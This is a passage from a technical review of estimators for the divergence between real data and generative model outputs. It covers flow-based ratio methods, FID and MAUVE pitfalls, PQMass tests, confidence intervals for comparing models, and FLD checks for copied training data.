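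Their theory assumes that the densities along the path never fall below some positive level, so it does not cover even a normal distribution on the whole real line. It also includes separate error terms for the coefficient network, the finite sample and imperfect training, and the exact integration removes none of them.

### Flows and flow-matched references

The flow-based method of Antipov and colleagues connects P and Q through noise instead of building a path directly between them. Both flows start from the same noise distribution, so the log ratio there is zero. Let u be the velocity field of the flow for P and u′ that of the flow for Q. Along a path that follows u, the log ratio changes with t at the rate

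divergence of (u′ − u) + (u′ − u) · (gradient of the log density of the flow for Q).

The divergence term accounts for the two flows expanding volume at different rates. The other term accounts for the path drifting relative to one flow because it follows the other. The method also trains a network to estimate the gradient, because computing it from the velocity requires dividing by a number close to zero near the data.

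With 100,000 samples from each of two normal distributions in 160 dimensions, the method's error was between 0.1 and 0.2 nats, compared with almost 0.9 for the time-score methods. The choice of training path hardly mattered there, but it made a large difference in 320 dimensions, where the true value is about 82 nats. The error was about 21 nats with the plain path and 1.16 with noise added to the path, compared with 2.15 and 3.55 for the time-score methods.

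*ENFR* (Lehman, Dong and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on comparing scientific models, still treats the density chasm as a basic weakness of classifier-based ratios. It avoids the chasm by fitting a flow to the data and using that as the reference distribution, so the two distributions are already close. It then trains a classifier to tell the flow's samples from the data, and corrects the flow by adding the classifier's log ratio to the flow's log density.

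On mixtures of three normal distributions with a known density, the corrected flow was the most accurate method in every test, and a time-score method was consistently the least accurate. Lehman and colleagues found that the time-score method's training targets varied enormously near the data. From about 512 dimensions, the correction became small and the flow was getting worse, even with five million training samples.

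This method estimates a distribution's density where that distribution has samples, which is easier than estimating q at real items the model almost never produces. An evaluator could correct one flow for P and another for Q and subtract the log densities. But the evaluator would learn the correction for Q from items near Q and have to apply it far from them. Another version fits one flow to the pooled samples from all the models being compared. If two distributions are far apart, that flow would approximate their mixture and leave the gap between them empty.

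### What the benchmarks test

The evidence that these methods can estimate very large divergences comes mainly from tests on correlated normal variables. Rhodes and colleagues recovered about 80 nats in 320 dimensions, and Choi and colleagues also matched the true values on this benchmark. The test is favourable because the 320 variables form 160 independent pairs that contribute 0.51 nats each, and the log ratio is a quadratic function. Rhodes and colleagues used quadratic classifiers, and Yu and colleagues built a quantity related to the covariance into their estimator. Such estimators already assume the right functional form, which makes extrapolation much safer than it would be for text embeddings.

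The closest thing to an image benchmark with a known answer used grids of handwritten characters. The networks received images, but only the characters' identities counted as random, so Rhodes and colleagues could calculate the true mutual information. Telescoping estimated it accurately up to about 35 nats. This is encouraging for structured images, although the randomness is much simpler than in photographs.

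On ordinary handwritten digits, the true ratio is unknown, so researchers compare estimated likelihoods. Telescoping from Gaussian noise improved the likelihood by about 360 nats per image over the noise distribution. With a better starting distribution, changing the number of waymarks between 5 and 30 changed the result by at most 0.03 bits per dimension. Over 784 pixels that is about 16 nats, nearly as much as the whole KL divergence in the six-step example, though Rhodes and colleagues call it minor. Building the waymarks from raw pixels instead of transformed ones lowered the likelihood by about 54 nats.

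These likelihoods are also unreliable in absolute terms. A density built from an estimated ratio may not add up to 1, and if it adds up to more than 1, its likelihoods are inflated. Choi and colleagues checked theirs with annealed importance sampling and found close agreement. When Yu and colleagues tried the same check, their estimate of the log normalising constant ranged from −1,100 to 650, depending on the step size. Chen, Zhao and colleagues report average log-likelihoods from 52 to 218 on one dataset, depending only on the shape of the bumps, so the highest value is not necessarily the most accurate.

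None of these methods has been validated on the task of this article, estimating a known divergence between real text or photographs and a modern model's output. On small colour photographs, the one-step method scored the test images in 38 seconds, compared with 284 for numerical integration. But the task was to recognise images from other collections, which a score can do well without being an accurate log ratio. In their genomics application, Antipov and colleagues also had no true ratios for individual cells to check their estimates against.

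There is also no agreed way to choose the path. Choi and colleagues left the question open, and *A Minimum Variance Path Principle for Accurate and Stable Score-Based Density Ratio* (2026) proposes adapting the path to the two distributions. Repeating the estimate with several paths is a practical precaution. The true log ratio does not depend on the path, so if the estimates differ widely, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the estimates may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

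Intermediate distributions also add no information about P or Q, since the evaluator builds them from the same two samples. Suppose the model in the six-step example instead output a real item once in 10,000 draws. KL(P‖Q) would fall from 18 nats to about 9. But 37 per cent of samples of 10,000 generated items would contain no real item, and from those samples every method in this section would give the same kind of estimate as before, near 18 nats if it worked well.

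## Comparing the estimators and checking a result

Nobody knows the true divergence between human writing and a language model's output, so researchers testing estimators on real text check whether the estimators rank models sensibly. Pillutla and colleagues did this in 2023 with 5,000 web texts generated by GPT-2 for each setting. They computed the MAUVE score in five ways, using k-means cells, nearest neighbours, kernel densities, a classifier and fitted normal distributions.

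The five methods gave largely similar rankings. The other four had rank correlations of 0.95 to 1.0 with the cell-based score, and each method, at its best settings, had a worst-case correlation of at least 0.857 with human ratings. The classifier missed one known ordering, that the small GPT-2 model writes better than the medium one under unaltered sampling. The Gaussian fit worked with 5 or 10 principal components of the embeddings but failed with 100. Pillutla and colleagues recommend the cell-based method as the default because it needs little computation or tuning.

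This is weak evidence that any of the methods is accurate, because the human ratings cover only eight systems, four model sizes with two decoding rules each. The average MAUVE scores rank these systems in the same order as the human ratings except for two swapped pairs of neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.952. Letting each score move by one standard deviation lowers the correlation to 0.857. Generative perplexity, a much cruder measure, reaches 0.810 when its scores can move by the same amount. Replacing the MAUVE score with the frontier integral raises the 0.857 to 0.929, mainly because it separates one pair of systems more clearly.

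The figure of 0.857 also depends on choosing the best settings for each method, which an evaluator without human ratings would have to guess. The test also doesn't measure the size of the divergence. Pillutla and colleagues used a different scaling constant c for each method, from 1 to 10, so the same score from two methods can mean different things.

Some other measures did worse on the same texts. GPT-2's writing gets worse with length, but the Fréchet distance rated longer texts as closer to human writing. Precision from neighbourhood balls rated the smallest GPT-2 model as the most human-like. It also rated the oldest of four StyleGAN image generators as the most realistic, although later versions had corrected visible flaws.

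### Scores on recent models

Some image generators now get better FID scores than real photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* compared the validation and training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and obtained an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators have reported scores of about 1.5 or less, although their images can still be clearly told apart from real ones.

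FID can also give misleading rankings. According to *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026), the generator Drifting-L has a better FID than iMF-XL/2 (1.24 against 1.48) but is worse on every other measure in the comparison. For example, its Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features is 213, while iMF-XL/2's is 139. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which more computation per image made the images visibly sharper but worsened the FID.

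*What FID Hides* (2026) gives an extreme example by adjusting random noise until its Inception features have nearly the same mean and covariance as those of real photographs. The resulting 512 images still looked like noise but had an FID of 24.7, while 512 real held-out photographs scored 58.6.

For text, MAUVE scores can bunch near either end of the scale. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports scores of 0.95 to 0.97 for language models imitating Reddit posts and people's messages to chatbots. GPT-2 xl scored 0.955 on web text in the 2023 test. The two studies used different embeddings and texts, so the similar scores do not mean the models are equally good.

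At the low end, *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports scores between 0.0096 and 0.0142 for two models that generate text by filling in hidden words over many rounds. With the usual c = 5, the lowest possible score is 1/252, or about 0.004, which occurs when the distributions do not overlap. Scores this close to the minimum indicate that the embedded real and generated texts are easy to tell apart, but they give little information about how much better one model is than the other.

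*ELF* reports a score of 0.831 on the same collection of web texts. It used a different embedding and a million reference texts instead of 5,000, and reported the best-scoring configuration for each number of sampling steps. Such choices can change a model's score. Kornhardt and colleagues found that the score of a fixed model varied with the number of samples and clusters, and *ACTG-ARL* found that weaker embedding models gave the same synthetic texts higher scores.

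### Checking a score

An evaluator can detect many of these problems with five checks:

1. Compare two halves of the real data, as when testing an embedding. The result is the floor, the score that a perfect model would typically get.
2. Compute the model's score at several sample sizes and plot the results.
3. Repeat the calculation with new generated samples, random seeds and cells.
4. Damage one of the real halves by a known amount, again as when testing an embedding.
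5. Compare models using the same sample sizes, embedding, number of cells, smoothing and item lengths.

The floor, which is the FID between two sets of real images, depends heavily on the sample size. *What FID Hides* measured 58.6 with 512 images and 19.5 with 2,500, while the full ImageNet sets gave 1.68. Image preparation may account for part of the difference. Some recent generators score below 1.68, so the floor is not a lower bound on what a generator can achieve, although *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) calls it one and prints it beside each generator's FID. A score well below the floor suggests that the developer optimised the generator for the metric or that the generator copies its training data.

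*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* makes scores easier to compare by dividing the generator's Fréchet distance by the distance for real validation images. A value of 2 means the generated images are twice as far from the training images as the validation images are.

Plotting the estimate against sample size shows whether it has settled. Suppose a frontier integral is 0.050 with 5,000 items from each source, 0.034 with 10,000 and 0.026 with 20,000. The second drop is half the first, which suggests a bias proportional to 1/n and a limit of 0.018. If the curve is still falling steeply at the largest sample, the evaluator should not report the last value as the divergence.

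The evaluator cannot assume the direction of the bias. *GEMCo* reports that MAUVE scores rise as the sample grows, but Pillutla and colleagues report that they fall.

Repeating the calculation shows which differences are too small to trust. In the GPT-2 test, the small model with nucleus sampling scored 0.906 and the extra-large model with unaltered sampling scored 0.908, each with a standard deviation of 0.005 over five runs, so the difference is too small to rank them. Rerunning with new seeds does not measure the uncertainty from having a limited number of real items, so the evaluator should also vary which real items are in the sample.

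To make the score easier to interpret, an evaluator can damage real data by a known amount and score it. Replacing 5 per cent of one half of the real data with obvious nonsense creates a total variation of 0.05 and a KL(P‖Q) of −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats, between the two halves. Repeating this with 1, 10 and 20 per cent lets the evaluator say, for example, that a model scores about as badly as real text with 10 per cent nonsense.

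The images being compared should also be in the same file format. In *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) made almost invisible changes to a strong generator's images, such as slight blurring or conversion to high-quality JPEG. The changed images then scored worse on the Fréchet distance than a weaker generator's images.

### Testing whether two samples differ

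Lemos, Sharief and colleagues (2024), in *PQMass*, test whether P and Q are identical by counting samples in regions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick reference points at random, half from the real sample and half from the generated one, and remove them from the samples.
2. Assign every remaining item to its nearest reference point, which divides the space into regions.
3. Pool the two samples to find the share of items in each region, and use it to calculate how many real and generated items each region would contain if the distributions were identical.
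4. For each of these counts, square the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divide by the expected number. Add up the results to get the chi-squared statistic.

If P and Q are identical and the regions contain enough items, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of regions minus 1. With 100 regions, a perfect model should score about 99.

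Suppose 50 real and 50 generated items fall into the four cells of the earlier example, with counts of (25, 15, 10, 0) for the real items and (25, 15, 5, 5) for the generated ones. The first two cells contribute nothing to the statistic. The expected count for each sample is 7.5 in the third cell, which contributes 1.67, and 2.5 in the fourth, which contributes 5. The statistic is therefore 6.67. Identical distributions would produce a value at least this large about 8 per cent of the time, and this probability is the p-value. With twice as many items in the same proportions, the statistic doubles and the p-value falls to 0.4 per cent.

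Lemos and colleagues describe the p-value as an estimate of the probability that the two distributions match across the regions. This is a mistake, because the p-value is calculated on the assumption that they match.

In experiments, the statistic followed the expected distribution over 16,384 comparisons of identical 100-dimensional distributions. It also detected when a sample was missing one of ten clusters, and it remained stable as the number of dimensions grew, while two other distances became noisier. Adding increasing noise to real ImageNet photographs raised the statistic from 96 to 108 at the lowest noise level and to 352 at ten times that variance.

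The test needs independent samples and a meaningful distance between items, which for text usually requires a good embedding. The test can miss a difference if the choice of regions is unlucky, so Lemos and colleagues recommend repeating it with new reference points.

*MIRA* (2026) argues that the p-value is unsuitable for ranking models because it depends on the sample size. With n items from each source and k regions, one remedy is to subtract k − 1 from the statistic and divide by n. This roughly estimates the sum of (p − q)²/(p + q) over the regions, an f-divergence that does not grow with the sample size.

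### How small a gap a test can detect

Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, give the rule that detecting a KL divergence of D nats with n real items requires nD to be of order 1 or more. The most powerful test adds up ln(p/q) over the items. Each real item contributes D on average, so the expected total is nD, which must be distinguishable from random variation of order 1. Detecting a gap of 0.001 nats therefore takes at least about 1,000 real items.

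Two normal distributions with variance 1 have a gap of 0.001 nats when their means are 0.045 apart. If the evaluator knows Q exactly and which way the mean might have shifted, a test at the 5 per cent level with 1,000 real items detects this gap only 41 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about 3,100 items.

The evaluator usually does not know what kind of difference to look for. For a statistic with J degrees of freedom, Badaracco and colleagues replace the threshold of 1 with √(J/2). A test with 100 regions has 99 degrees of freedom, so detecting a gap of 0.001 nats takes about 7,000 items. With 500 regions, it takes about 16,000. Even these figures assume that grouping the items loses none of the gap and that the evaluator knows the model's probability for each region, for example from a very large generated sample.

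A statistical test will reject almost any fitted model if the test set is large enough. Even if the true distribution belongs to the family being fitted, estimating s parameters from N training items leaves an average KL divergence of about s/(2N) when N is much larger than s. Badaracco and colleagues fitted normal distributions to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples from a normal distribution. Each time, the test rejected the fitted model once the test set was larger than the training set.

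One approach is to test whether the data are compatible with the model within the uncertainty of its fit. For mixtures of normal distributions in a few dimensions, this made it possible to trust a model on test sets up to ten times larger than the standard test allowed. The method is not practical for large neural networks, so evaluators of text or image generators should report the size of the gap between model and data as well as whether a test detected it.

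### Confidence intervals for the difference between two models

An evaluator who can compute the densities of two models can compare them without knowing p, because the entropy of the data cancels. Gao, Sun and Su (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, turn this into a confidence interval. For each of n real test items, compute the difference ln q₁(x) − ln q₂(x). If the differences have mean d and standard deviation s, the 90 per cent interval is

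d ± 1.645 × s/√n.

An interval entirely above zero means that the first model has the lower KL(P‖Q). Both models are evaluated on the same items, so variation that affects their log densities equally also cancels. Gao and colleagues prove that, up to constant multiples, KL is the only f-divergence with a smooth f for which the difference between two models is an average over P of a function that depends only on the two models. This simple interval is therefore not available for total variation or the frontier integral.

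A test of the method compared a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 at 50 and 100 denoising steps. The FIDs were 4.67 for 50 steps and 4.16 for 100. The interval for the difference was 16.6 to 17.4 nats, with the 100-step version closer to the data. That is only about 0.008 bits per dimension, and the interval does not account for numerical error in the densities, which can be much larger for diffusion models.

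On Wikipedia text, the smallest GPT-2 model's KL divergence was 68 to 72 nats per line higher than the largest model's. (The paper prints this interval with the opposite sign from the one its definition gives.) Storing the largest model's numbers at lower precision made no detectable difference, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.008 nats.

With 100 items or fewer, the differences may be too skewed for the usual interval formula. Gao and colleagues use an Edgeworth expansion to adjust the interval for skewness and heavy tails. In a comparison of two language models on 50 trivia questions, the usual interval included zero, but the adjusted one did not.

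The interval still fails when the sample misses a rare event that matters. In the three-point construction, a sample of 10,000 real items usually gives only zero differences, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0 even though the models' KL divergences differ by 10 nats. Truncated decoding also breaks the method because it makes some differences infinite.

When only samples from the models are available, the best-supported option is an interval for the difference in maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In simulations with 10-dimensional normal distributions, these intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should, but they detected differences less often than the density method did. On CIFAR-10, the MMD interval comparing 50 steps with 100 included zero.

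Gao and colleagues also tried subtracting one nearest-neighbour estimate of KL divergence from another and using resampling to form an interval for the difference. These intervals were unreliable. The two estimates can have different biases, and resampling measures how much an estimate varies, not how far its average is from the truth.

### Copied training data

The standard FID for CIFAR-10 compares 50,000 generated images with the 50,000 training images. A program that returned the training images would get a perfect score of 0. Jiralerspong and colleagues call this program "copycat" and show that with separate test images, it no longer scores 0 but still beats the best generators they compared.

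Copycat does so well because the training images are themselves a sample from P, so comparing them with test images is like comparing two halves of the real data. For continuous data, its true KL(P‖Q) is infinite, but estimates from embeddings and cells do not show this.

Repeated outputs would reveal a small training set. Among 10,000 random draws from 50,000 training images, about 1,000 pairs would be identical. With a billion training items, there would usually be none.

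The comparison of training and held-out data suggested for classifier tests can also use other scores, if the two sets are the same size. With FID, however, Jiralerspong and colleagues found that the difference was only a weak signal of copying and did not always grow as they added copies.

Their Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) makes copying reduce the estimated density of the test data:

1. Embed the generated, training and test images, usually with DINOv2.
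2. Place a normal distribution around each generated image, as in kernel density estimation, but give each one its own width.
3. Choose the widths that maximise the likelihood of the training images.
4. Compute the average log-likelihood of the test images, multiply by −100/d, where d is the number of dimensions, and subtract a constant so that a perfect model scores about 0.

FLD penalises copying through the widths of its normal distributions. If a normal distribution is fitted to one training image at distance δ from its centre, its best width is δ/√d. For an exact copy, δ = 0, so the width shrinks towards zero and the distribution gives almost no density to the test images. Poor images and missing kinds of image also lower the test likelihood, so FLD responds to all three faults.

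The evaluator subtracts the test FLD from the training FLD to separate copying from the other faults. A negative result, or FLD gap, means the model fits the training images better than the test images. Jiralerspong and colleagues gradually replaced generated images with training images, after applying the same blur, crop or other change to both. Of the four measures they compared, only the FLD gap consistently detected the copies under every change.

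Among the ImageNet generators tested, DiT-XL/2 had the best FLD, 1.98, but also the most negative gap, −0.99. A good FLD therefore does not rule out copying. The CIFAR-10 images that FLD marked as most suspicious included near-copies of a car that appears several times in the training set. FLD can also miss small faults. Lemos and colleagues found that adding slight noise to real photographs improved the score from 9.29 to 8.40.

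PQMass can also be used to check for copying, which makes the counts agree more closely than they would for independent samples. If a model draws at random from exactly the training items used in the test, the expected statistic with 100 regions falls from 99 to about 50. Lemos and colleagues therefore treat unusually low values on training data as a sign of copying.

### Choosing an estimator

| Situation | Estimator | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
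|---|---|---|---|
| Densities of both models available | Mean difference in log density, with an interval | No truncated decoding, and no important rare events missing from the sample | Infinite values, or a few items that dominate the mean |
| Thousands of embedded texts or images, models to rank | Frontier integral or MAUVE from k-means cells | Cells separate good items from bad ones | Ranking changes with the seed, sample size or number of cells |
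| Smooth data in a few dimensions | Nearest neighbours | The density changes little between neighbours | Estimate keeps moving as the sample grows, or there are many duplicates |
| Features close to normally distributed | Gaussian fit or Fréchet distance | Means and covariances capture the difference | Model scores better than held-out real data |
| Samples overlap, with enough data for training | Classifier on a frozen embedding | Classifier can represent the density ratio | Almost perfect accuracy on held-out items |
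| Samples barely overlap, and the size of the KL divergence matters | Chain of intermediate distributions | Learned ratios remain accurate away from their training items | Different paths give different answers |
| Only samples available, interval needed for two models | Difference in MMD | Kernel responds to the relevant faults | No response to known damage |
| Need to know only whether P and Q differ | PQMass or classifier accuracy | Independent samples | Result changes with the regions or the training run |
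| Possible copying of training data | FLD on training and test data | Test items are absent from the training data | No response when the evaluator adds known copies |
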